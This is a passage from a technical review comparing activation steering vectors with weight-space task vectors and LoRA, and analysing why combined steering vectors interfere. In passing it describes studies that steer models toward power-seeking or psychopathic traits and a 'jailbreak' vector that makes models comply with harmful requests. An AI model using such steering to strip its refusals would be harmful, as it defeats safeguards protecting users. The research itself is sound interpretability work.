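where $W_1$ reduces the stream to a few dimensions (usually eight) and $W_2$ expands it again. In their main comparison they leave out $\phi$, which makes the result $(I + W_2W_1)h$. That is a learned map with a different shift for every input, and it has more in common with a LoRA than with a contrastive steering vector.

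They also tested a version with one fixed trained vector per layer, which allows a direct comparison. The figures give the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six tests of reading, common sense, science, mathematics and nested lists:

| | Share of parameters trained | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.4% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
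| Input-dependent map, rank 8 | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One fixed vector per layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

Steering with the input-dependent map came within a point of full fine-tuning. Fixed vectors did 2.4 to 4 points worse than the map. Much of the shortfall in Qwen3 came from the nested lists, where a model has to work through a long expression. Full fine-tuning scored 77.1% there, the map 74.0% and the fixed vectors 65.3%. But in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vectors came within two points of full fine-tuning on average.

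### Functions that need both

Adila and colleagues also prove that their kind of steering and a change to the MLP's last matrix can express different functions. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a block computes $x + F(x)$, where $F(x) = \max(0, x)$, and the target output is $|x|$. For inputs −1 and 1, the block outputs −1 and 2, but the target is 1 for both.

Changing the weight on $F$ gives $x + wF(x)$, which stays at −1 for the input −1 because $F$ is zero there. Multiplying the block's output by a constant also fails, since −1 needs a factor of −1 and 2 needs a factor of ½. A fixed steering vector would have to add 2 in one case and subtract 1 in the other. But setting $w = -2$ and multiplying the result by −1 gives

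$$-(x - 2F(x)) = |x|$$

The weight change controls $F(x)$ separately from $x$, and the steering map controls what happens to $x$ itself. But the proof keeps $F$ fixed, while full fine-tuning can change both $F$ and the earlier layers, so the proof doesn't show that steering can do anything full fine-tuning can't.

This suggested training a LoRA and a steering map together. Done naively, that gained little, because the two learned nearly the same shifts. (This is itself good evidence that weight changes and activation changes can do the same work.) Adila and colleagues then forced them apart. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions that the LoRA writes to, they replace $W_2$ with

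$$(I - VV^\top)W_2$$

which removes those directions from the steering map's output.

They report that joint training gains up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the gap on a reading test with Llama 3.2 1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But the steering map alone scored 86.2%, and a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and test, joint training beat the best single method in four, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied in one and lost in four. Gains that small are comparable to the variation between repeated runs. The functions may differ in theory, but combining the methods looks to have little practical benefit.

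### Cross-task linearity

Even when single shifts depend on the input, *adding* weight changes might still amount to adding activation shifts. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that it often does, at least roughly. Their study extends the earlier finding about averaged weights and averaged activations to models fine-tuned on different tasks. If $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ of a model with weights $\theta$, then *cross-task linearity* means that

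$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_2)$$

for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Blending the weights of two models approximately blends their activations.

The consequence for task vectors takes two steps. Drop the layer index and let $s_i(x) = f(\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_i) - f(\theta_0)$ be the shift that task vector $\tau_i$ causes in the activations for input $x$. The weights $\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2)$ lie halfway between $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_1$ and $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_2$, so

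$$f(\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2)) \approx \tfrac12 f(\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_1) + \tfrac12 f(\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_2)$$

Likewise, $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_i$ lies halfway between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_i$, which gives $f(\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_i) \approx f(\theta_0) + 2s_i(x)$. Substituting this gives

$$f(\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2)) \approx f(\theta_0) + s_1(x) + s_2(x)$$

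Adding two task vectors would then be much like steering with two shifts at once, except that each shift still depends on the input.

Zhou and colleagues compared the blended model's activations with the blend of the two models' activations on inputs from both tasks. The two nearly matched in length, and their cosine similarity was close to 1, clearly higher than the similarity between the two models' own activations. They found this in small image networks and, for sums of task vectors, in image transformers and T5. *SyMerge* (2024) separately reports high cosine similarities for all seven pairs of tasks in the smallest CLIP-sized image transformer.

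Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to steering. They ran two fine-tuned image models up to the ninth block, averaged their activations and passed the average through the remaining blocks of the original model. The averaged activations let those blocks do both tasks, while activations from one fine-tuned model supported only that model's task. Subtracting a task's activation shift from the original model's activations lowered accuracy on that task but barely changed performance on the pre-training task, much as subtracting the task vector does.

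Why would a nonlinear network behave like this? Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for a single output of the network:

$$\big|f(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha f(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)f(\theta_2)\big| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\kappa}{2}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2 + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $\kappa$ limits the curvature of $f$ as a function of the weights. At $\alpha = ½$ the main term is $\kappa/8$ times the squared distance, the same form as Song and Zheng's bound on the loss of a merged model. Experiments with a small image network also point to pre-training. More of it made the activations blend more linearly, whereas the length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

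Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues lost accuracy when they linearised CLIP. Zhou and colleagues' finding is compatible with that loss, because they leave the network as it is and claim only that its activations blend approximately.

### Why approximate addition can still interfere

Those cosines are limited evidence about interference. Even if two shifts add up perfectly, the second can still make the first task's answers worse, so cross-task linearity is a weaker property than weight disentanglement.

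The cosine between whole activations is also a weak test, because the predicted and actual activations share most of what the original model computed. Suppose the shared part has length 10, a typical shift has length 1, and the prediction is off by a vector of length 1 at right angles to the shared part. The cosine is still about 0.995, although the error is as large as the shift. Comparing the predicted and actual shifts would be a stricter test.

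According to *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the part of a merged model's activations that linearity leaves unexplained is small, but its direction, rather than its size, causes interference. If so, a good linear approximation can leave out the part that causes interference.

Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work, and the evidence there is less clear-cut. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) presents a merging method that relies on a linear relation between weight differences and activation differences. The method gave unpredictable results on whole models, which the paper attributes to the relation being too weak at that level. It therefore works on smaller parts of the network.

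### Do they respond to strength in the same way?

Xu and colleagues put steering, LoRA and ordinary weight changes into one formula for the shift in a layer's output:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

Steering uses only $\Delta b$, a standard LoRA uses only a low-rank $\Delta W$, and fine-tuning may use both. This algebra adds nothing to the bias identity and is less informative than an experiment that varied the strength of all three methods at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

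For each question, they took two matched answers, one that shows a trait (such as power-seeking) and one that shows its opposite. They define *preference* as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and *utility* as the log-odds of the sum of the two probabilities. Utility is meant to measure whether the model still gives a sensible answer of either kind.

The curves looked much alike for all three methods. Preference rose almost in a straight line at low strength, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this with a region of activations that the model handles well because training kept its activations there. Moving along a trait's direction raises preference, but moving out of the region makes later layers unreliable. They model the loss of reliability, for positive strengths, as

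$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

with separate constants for negative strengths, and fit preference as $(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + c$.

Most of the fits explained over 95% of the variation. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, and a smooth curve with that many could fit a lot of S-shaped data whatever the mechanism. We would also expect similar curves from almost any intervention that eventually breaks the model. The curves do support tuning the strength of both kinds of vector.

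The same study shows how much depends on where a steering vector comes from. These are results on a multiple-choice test for psychopathic traits, where chance is 50%, and a power-seeking score from 0 to 4 given by a language model. All the trained methods used an ordinary fine-tuning objective:

| | Gemma, psychopathy (%) | Gemma, power-seeking | Qwen, psychopathy (%) | Qwen, power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
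| Original model | 50 | 1.87 | 50 | 2.24 |
| Weight change | 100 | 3.50 | 97 | 3.53 |
| LoRA | 100 | 3.41 | 99 | 3.05 |
| Trained vector | 97 | 3.30 | 97 | 3.58 |
| Difference of averages | 53 | 2.95 | 55 | 3.17 |

On the psychopathy test, a trained vector did almost as well as the weight changes, while the difference of average activations barely beat chance. The gap was smaller on power-seeking, and in Qwen the difference of averages scored higher than the LoRA. When fine-tuning outperforms contrastive steering in an experiment, the reason may be that only the fine-tuned weights were trained for the task.

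### A translation that failed

If weight changes and activation directions correspond closely, it should be possible to use activation directions to filter a weight change. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues tried this in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (May 2026), using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions, or features, chosen from thousands. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on number theory with a LoRA, found features that were more active on number theory than on other mathematics, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay along those features.

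Almost nothing was left. The filtered change kept 2.1% of the original's size with 16,000 features per layer and 3.5% with 262,000. (They call this quantity energy, but it is a ratio of lengths, not of squared lengths.) These are the scores on 540 number theory problems:

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6 |
| Whole weight change, all 34 layers | 30.0 |
| Filtered weight change, selected layers | 33.9 |
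| Unfiltered weight change, 14 selected layers | 39.4 |

Only the unfiltered change in selected layers significantly improved the original model. Lei and colleagues conclude that features describe how a model represents information, while task vectors describe how its computation changes, so neither can replace the other.

The evidence is weaker than a loss of 97% suggests. For each feature direction $d_j$, their printed formula keeps the quantity

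$$\frac{d_j^\top\,\Delta W\,d_j}{d_j^\top d_j}$$

which measures how far the change maps a direction back onto itself. It discards everything that reads one feature and writes another, which is most of what a weight matrix does. A random change to a square matrix of width 2,560, the width of this model's residual stream, would keep only about $1/\sqrt{2560}$, or 2%, of its length even with a complete set of orthogonal directions. If their code, which is not public, follows the formula, a loss of this size is close to what chance would give. The accuracy gap between the filtered and unfiltered changes is also uncertain. On 540 problems, a simple test of 39.4% against 33.9% gives a p-value of about 0.06.

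The experiment rules out the shortcut of reducing a weight change to one number per activation feature. A better way to translate the change into activation terms is to run the changed layer on real inputs and average the shifts $\Delta W h$, as Wang and colleagues did with their LoRAs.

### A one-way correspondence

A fixed steering vector can be translated exactly into a weight change, but the reverse translation is only approximate. Adding a fixed vector at every token after a linear layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, whatever the vector's strength, and two such vectors add up to a single bias change. A fixed vector can replace a weight change to the extent that the activation shifts caused by the weight change are nearly constant. This seems to be a fair approximation for simple traits and a poorer one for long calculations. Cross-task linearity is also approximate, and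 researchers have tested it mostly outside large language models.

Weight changes and steering vectors can interfere differently, even though both are vectors that we add. A weight change can have no effect on another task's inputs because $\Delta W h$ can be zero for them, as it was for the input (1, 1) above, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts every input by the same amount.

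## Do steering vectors interfere for the same reasons as task vectors?

The work on merged weights offers five explanations for interference. Each has some counterpart among steering vectors, but they differ in importance:

| Cause proposed for merged weights | Counterpart among steering vectors |
|---|---|
| Opposite signs | The count depends on the choice of axes, so a negative cosine is a better measure |
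| Redundant small entries | They exist, but there is no good evidence that they cause interference |
| Unequal lengths | Common and easy to remove, although vectors of equal length can differ in effect |
| Overlapping directions | Common and often far above chance, with some evidence of harm |
| Non-linear interaction | Can affect even orthogonal vectors, but few experiments isolate it |

Steering also has a difficulty of its own, which comes from adding the same shift to every text.

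### A fixed vector reaches every input

Weight disentanglement requires that each task vector not change the model's outputs on other tasks' inputs, and a weight change $\Delta W$ can come close to this. If $\Delta W$ has rank $r$ with equal singular values, and an input points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $\Delta W$ typically changes the layer's output by about $\sqrt{r/d}$ of the largest possible amount. For a rank-8 LoRA in a model of width 4,096, that is 4.4%. Real inputs share many directions, so the true figure is probably higher.

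For a steering vector added at every token, the corresponding figure is always 100%. Such a vector can meet the disentanglement condition only if later layers ignore the shift on other tasks' inputs. Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment suggests this is possible, but averaging activations does nothing to make it happen. Some methods therefore make the shift depend on the input. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's activation with the direction of each desired behaviour and corrects only the activations that point the wrong way.

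Disentanglement doesn't suit pairs like politeness and brevity, where the aim is that each effect survives the presence of the other. Let $B(h)$ be a score for politeness, $v_1$ the politeness vector and $v_2$ the brevity vector. To second order, adding $v_2$ to a model already steered with $v_1$ changes politeness by

$$B(h+v_1+v_2) - B(h+v_1) \approx g \cdot v_2 + \tfrac12 v_2^\top H v_2 + v_1^\top H v_2$$

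where $g$ is the gradient of $B$ at $h$ and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The terms without $v_1$ give the effect of the brevity vector on politeness when it acts alone. The term $v_1^\top H v_2$ appears only when both vectors are present, so it is the non-linear interaction. An experimenter can separate the two by also running the brevity vector alone and scoring politeness.

This formula does not include the cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$. The cosine is a good proxy for $g \cdot v_2$ only if the politeness vector points roughly along the gradient, which a difference of average activations may not do. Iurada and colleagues' condition for task vectors also concerns gradients rather than the cosine between the vectors.

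### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.016 for steering vectors in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and 0.000012 for task vectors over 7 billion weights, so chance overlap is about 1,300 times larger for steering vectors.

Chance overlap is still small for a few vectors. If $v_2$ is a random vector as long as $v_1$, it changes the stream along $v_1$ by about 1.6% of what $v_1$ adds. With $K$ such vectors, the disturbances partly cancel and typically total $\sqrt{K/d}$ of what $v_1$ adds, which is 5% for ten vectors, 10% for 41 and 50% for about a thousand. Chance overlap therefore can't explain why two or three steering vectors fail together, though it could matter when combining dozens. For task vectors over 7 billion weights, even a thousand others would cause a disturbance of only 0.04%.

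These figures assume that each vector spreads its length evenly over all dimensions. But *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a small number of coordinates hold a disproportionate share of the squared length of a direction for refusing harmful requests. If two vectors had nearly all their length spread evenly over the same 100 coordinates, random signs would give a typical cosine of 0.1 instead of 0.016. A safer baseline would come from vectors built in the same model by the same method, but from shuffled examples.

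Vectors with related meanings overlap far more than this. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from four kinds of prompt cue in Gemma 3 12B. Three of the vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The fourth was not aligned with the others. Ghasemi and colleagues compared vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert. Both magnitudes are about 25 times the chance level for that model.

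Some overlap between steering vectors comes from how they were built. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) made one vector for Steven Spielberg's style and one for Martin Scorsese's. For each vector, they averaged the activations over 100 passages based on the director's films and subtracted the average over a shared set of 100 neutral passages. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.29, which Sahoo and Shenk attribute to the emotional content that the directors share. But subtracting a common baseline raises the cosine whatever the passages are about, as it did for Khan and colleagues' task vectors.

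### Signs, small entries and lengths

Counting sign conflicts makes little sense in a space without a privileged basis, because the count depends on the choice of axes. For example, the orthogonal vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) conflict at their second coordinate, but rotating the axes can turn them into (2.24, 0) and (0, −2.24), which don't conflict. The uneven coordinates of the refusal direction suggest that the axes of trained models are not entirely arbitrary, but that is a weak reason to trust a count of signs.

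A negative cosine stays negative under rotation. When two vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, their sum has a component of $1 + c$ along each of them. For the concise and expert tones this is 0.55, so each vector loses almost half its strength. For the casual and empathetic tones it is 1.46, which may make both tones too strong. Task vectors with negative cosines cancel in the same way.

Steering vectors contain redundant entries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) set 85% to 96% of the entries of refusal vectors to zero and kept most of the effect. A causal analysis of the model helped them choose the entries. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, by contrast, the smallest-magnitude entries did not steer the model by themselves, even with a comparable number of dimensions.

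Redundancy matters in merging mainly because small entries dilute an average. Steering vectors are usually summed at strengths the experimenter picks, so there is no average to dilute. Small entries also contribute little to the overlap between steering vectors. If a set of coordinates holds 10% of each vector's squared length, it can add at most 0.1 to their cosine similarity, and usually adds much less.

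Unequal vector length is a more practical problem. Among the five personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues tested in Llama 3.2 3B, vector lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7, 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed between layers. If two orthogonal vectors differ in length by a factor of 2.8, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter.

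Rescaling the vectors to equal length, as Panickssery and colleagues did, fixes this within a layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that it does not make strengths comparable between layers or models, so that study also expresses each strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream at the layer. The strengths used can differ greatly between models. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) scaled all their vectors to length 1 and then settled on strengths of 4 to 8 for Llama models and 40 to 80 for Qwen models.

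### Does overlap predict failure?

Kang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they steered language and behaviour together and scored the generated text. They used two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). One set of vectors made a model answer an English prompt in one of nine other languages, one vector made it comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), and one made it concise. They added each vector at a layer where it worked well, which in the smaller Llama model was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the two behaviours.

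The vectors for language and jailbreak were almost orthogonal, and in all four models, combining them worked better on average than asking for both in the prompt. The vectors for language and conciseness had slightly positive cosines in late layers. Combining them generally worked worse than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Combining all three vectors worked better than prompting in every model, but prompting is a weak baseline when jailbreaking is one of the aims, because the models often refuse.

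Within a combination, scores tended to fall most, compared with language steering alone, for languages whose cosine with the behaviour vector was further from zero. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the jailbreak vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest late-layer cosines. Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and there are two other reasons for caution.

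They added the vectors in the first half of the network, but the informative cosines come from late layers, where they added none. The score can also fall without any interference, because it is a harmonic mean of two measures for language alone and of three for language with jailbreak. If language steering scores 0.9 on both of its measures and the jailbreak vector scores 0.6 on its own measure, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.77 even if neither vector affects the other.

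Lu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern without steering in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026). They asked language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those where the model could answer each step separately. For each question, they compared the activations for the two separate steps. To measure interference, they added up the absolute cosines between each concept and the others, took the largest total, and divided it by the number of concepts. For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine between them.

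In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell as the measure rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. Grouping averages out the scatter, so the measure predicts accuracy on any single question much less well. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same relationship, as did small transformers trained on artificial commands. These experiments score the models' answers and show an association, but they don't establish its cause. Two steps with similar activations may be hard to combine for some other reason.

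The cosines mostly reflected the type of prompt until Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation of each cluster of similar prompts. Cosines between steering vectors may need the same correction if the vectors are computed from examples that differ in format.

### A bound for almost orthogonal features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, give a theoretical reason to expect harm from overlap. They assume that a model stores each concept as a direction of length 1 and reads all of them back linearly. They then compare the output after strengthening one concept with the output if no other concept had changed. Averaged over the $n$ concepts, the intervention contributes at most

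$$\tfrac12\,\|A\|^2\,s^2\,(n-1)\,\mu$$

to the squared error in the output probabilities. Here $s$ is the strength of the intervention, $\|A\|$ is the most that the output layer can amplify a vector, and $\mu$ is the average squared cosine between two different concepts. (The full bound has another term for errors that exist before the intervention.)

With only two concepts, $(n-1)\mu$ is the squared cosine. Doubling the strength then quadruples the bound, and raising the cosine from 0.016 to 0.45 multiplies it by about 830. For small numbers of vectors, the theorem is therefore consistent with the view that overlap in meaning matters rather than chance overlap.

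With many concepts, even near-orthogonality is not enough to make the bound small. The experiment used 65,536 directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. So many directions can't all be orthogonal. A standard inequality, the Welch bound, implies that $(n-1)\mu$ is at least

$$\frac{65{,}536}{2{,}304} - 1 \approx 27$$

however well one arranges them. Thousands of tiny overlaps add up, although most of them may involve concepts that are irrelevant to the text.

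Miller and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between its directions, inserted it in the middle of a language model and fine-tuned the model around it. Then, 3,960 times, they replaced the direction for one man's name with the direction for another's in school mathematics problems. The generated text contained the new name in 74.9% of cases with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, while mathematical accuracy barely changed.

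That is evidence from generated text that less overlap makes an edit cleaner. But the swap replaces one concept with another rather than combining two behaviours. The two weaker penalties also gave mixed results, as the edited solutions shared less wording with the unedited ones than they did with no penalty.

### Interaction in later layers

Two orthogonal steering vectors can still interfere because each layer of a typical transformer first normalises its input to roughly the same length, so adding one vector shrinks the other. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and two vectors of length 5 are orthogonal to it and to each other. After normalisation, the first vector's share of the total length is $5/\sqrt{125} = 0.45$ when it acts alone and $5/\sqrt{150} = 0.41$ when the second is present. If both vectors have length 10, the share drops from 0.71 to 0.58. Adding the vectors also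 weakens the stream's original content.

In practice, normalisation can substantially affect how well even a single vector works. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a trained vector worked less well when added after layer 24 than after the next layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that adding it just after the next layer's normalisation step largely closed the gap.

Attention may be a smaller source of interaction. Cheng and colleagues steered refusal while holding all the attention scores, which set how much each token takes from the others, at their unsteered values. Performance fell by only 8.83% across three families of models. With fixed scores, an attention head is a linear function of its normalised input, so the effects of two vectors on that input would add in the head's output. If fixing the scores matters as little with two vectors, most of the interaction would have to come from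 normalisation and the MLPs, but nobody has tested this.

The same study adds to the evidence that vectors with a low cosine aren't necessarily independent. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to obtain refusal vectors, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them. Yet the connections the vectors worked through in later layers overlapped by around 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector could carry most of the effect of another. Some overlap was to be expected because all three vectors were for refusal. Whether vectors for different behaviours also compete for the same connections is an open question.

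*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Yunpeng Zhou, 2026) offers a theory of how small overlaps might grow. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, sets negative numbers to zero. If interference is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, ReLU gives it a positive average of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4\sigma$, so it no longer cancels out, an effect Zhou calls a ratchet.

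This basic effect is real, but the argument that random variation in overlap makes it worse contains a sign error. It treats the square root as a convex function when it is concave, so such variation would lower the average. Zhou also derives a density of active features above which combination must collapse. If $\gamma$ is the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions, and $\delta$ is the same ratio for all features, the threshold solves

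$$\sqrt{\gamma} + \sqrt{2(\delta-\gamma)\log\frac{e(\delta-\gamma)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}} = 1$$

For $\delta = 8$, the value used in the experiment, the second term exceeds 5 for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the equation has no solution. That makes the reported match between theory and data hard to interpret.

The experiment added together directions for visual attributes, such as "red" and "cylinder", in Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text. The directions for related attributes had cosines of about 0.15, roughly ten times the chance level, and combinations of real attributes activated unrelated features somewhat sooner than the random baseline did. Zhou measured feature activation, not generated text, so we can't tell from this result when the model's answers would suffer.

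### Mixing two film directors

Sahoo and Shenk did generate text. They steered a 14-billion-parameter model with mixtures of their Spielberg and Scorsese vectors, both scaled to length 1:

$$v = (1-a)\,v_{\text{Spielberg}} + a\,v_{\text{Scorsese}}$$

They describe the vectors as opposing, but a cosine of +0.29 means that they partly agree. At twice the standard strength, perplexity was about 28 for pure Spielberg and 20 for pure Scorsese, but only 8 to 9 for mixtures with a quarter or a half of Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk explain this by length. With cosine $\rho$, the squared length of the mixture is

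$$\|v\|^2 = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

so the even mixture has length 0.80 and disturbs the model less. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing mixtures and pure vectors at the same length. It also applies only because the two weights add up to 1. Adding both vectors at full strength, as one would to get two behaviours at once, gives a length of 1.61.

Sahoo and Shenk mainly claim that the Spielberg vector dominates. A classifier judged almost all the text to be in Spielberg's style, with an average probability of about 0.97 even when the mixture was three-quarters Scorsese. But steering with the Scorsese vector alone reached only 0.49 for Scorsese's style, so that vector may be weak. Sahoo and Shenk reject this explanation because the even mixture looked like Spielberg at every strength they tried, but changing the overall strength doesn't change the balance between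 the two vectors. They also report that the mixture is equally similar to both vectors at $a \approx 0.4$, as if Spielberg had more weight. For two vectors of equal length, that point must be at 0.5.

The scores for moral tone, which run from −1 (dark) to +1 (optimistic), are equally puzzling. The darkest text, at −0.38, came from the mixture with only a quarter of Scorsese, while pure Scorsese scored about zero. When Sahoo and Shenk added each pure vector at layer 28 alone, tone shifted as intended, by +0.47 for Spielberg and −0.50 for Scorsese. They added the mixtures at 19 layers, so the combined steering may have been far too strong, which may explain the odd results better than a conflict between the two styles.

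## Do trimming and sign election work on steering vectors?

Trimming and sign election repair merged weights one coordinate at a time and would be easy to run on steering vectors, but nobody seems to have published a test of TIES-Merging or DARE on several steering vectors at once. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four ways of combining up to four vectors, none of which trims entries or elects signs. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) notes that vectors for different attributes can cancel each other, but it addresses this by training the vectors to be orthogonal and limiting how many act on each token. The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of a calculation about coordinates and experiments that mostly trim one vector at a time.

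### Sign election depends on the axes

The steering vectors $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ are orthogonal and have length 1. No coordinate is nonzero in both, so their signs never conflict, and sign election followed by the disjoint mean gives $(1, 1)$, the same as the plain sum.

Now describe the same two vectors with rotated axes, so that $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$. They are still orthogonal and still have length 1. The signs conflict at the first coordinate, where 0.8 outweighs 0.6, so the merged entry is 0.8. At the second coordinate the signs agree, and the mean of 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.7. The dot product with each original vector shows how much of it the merge keeps:

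$$(0.8, 0.7)\cdot u = 0.64 + 0.42 = 1.06, \qquad (0.8, 0.7)\cdot v = -0.48 + 0.56 = 0.08$$

The merge keeps all of $u$ and almost none of $v$, although only the axes have changed. The plain sum in these axes is $(0.2, 1.4)$, and its dot product with each vector is still 1.

Other rotations give other results:

| Rotation | $u$ | $v$ | Merged vector | Kept of $u$ | Kept of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
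| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1° | (1.00, 0.02) | (−0.02, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.51) | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 37° | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.7) | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 37° the other way | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.08 | 1.06 |

Even a 1° rotation halves $v$'s strength, because $u$ then has a tiny positive entry at the second coordinate and the mean divides by two instead of one. Rotating the other way makes $v$ the stronger vector.

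Trimming fixes the 1° case. If we keep only the larger entry of each vector, the merge keeps 1.02 of $u$ and 0.98 of $v$. At 37°, the same trimming gives $(0.8, 0.8)$, which keeps 1.12 of $u$ but only 0.16 of $v$.

### The same calculation for long vectors

Real steering vectors have thousands of entries, so sign election keeps each vector's sign at some coordinates and rejects it at others. Suppose the entries $a$ of $u$ and $b$ of $v$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Any two orthogonal vectors of equal length look roughly like this after a random rotation, apart from scale.

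Let $m$ be the merged entry. At half the coordinates the signs agree, and $m = (a+b)/2$. At the other half, $m$ is whichever entry has the larger magnitude. In a conflict, the dot product with $u$ gains $a^2$ where $u$'s entry wins and loses $|ab|$ where $v$'s entry wins. On average this comes to $(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{2\pi}) - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} = \tfrac14$. Adding the coordinates where the signs agree gives

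$$\mathbb{E}[ma] = \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{2\pi}\right) + \tfrac14 \approx 0.66$$

$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{2\pi}\right) + \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\right) \approx 1.23$$

The merged vector therefore has a cosine of $0.66/\sqrt{1.23} \approx 0.59$ with $u$ and, by symmetry, with $v$, compared with 0.71 for the plain sum.

Most of this loss comes from the averaging. Adding the agreeing entries instead, as the FusionBench version of TIES-Merging does, gives a cosine of 0.68. Full TIES-Merging, at its usual setting of 20%, gives 0.54. Trimming followed by a plain sum gives 0.57, so trimming causes most of the loss here. After trimming, both vectors have an entry at only 4% of coordinates, so the sign election has little effect.

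The result of election without trimming splits neatly into two parts:

$$m = 0.66\,(u + v) + e$$

where $e$ is orthogonal to both vectors and 0.60 times as long as either. The first part is just the plain sum at two-thirds strength. The direction of $e$ depends on the axes, and averaging the result over all possible rotations makes $e$ vanish. So sign election can beat a plain sum of the right strength only if $e$ does something useful, which requires the axes of the residual stream to mean something.

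### Do the axes of the residual stream mean anything?

In theory, trimming and sign election shouldn't work on steering vectors, since the residual stream has no privileged basis. Most current language models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Although the gains act on individual coordinates, *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, folds them into the neighbouring weight matrices. The rest of RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so one can still rotate the stream. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step can be moved into the adjacent matrices as well.

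*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way gives the same output as the original for every input. If a developer steers each model with the sum of its own two steering vectors, their outputs will still be identical. If the developer combines the vectors by sign election instead, the outputs will generally differ, even though the two models compute the same function without steering.

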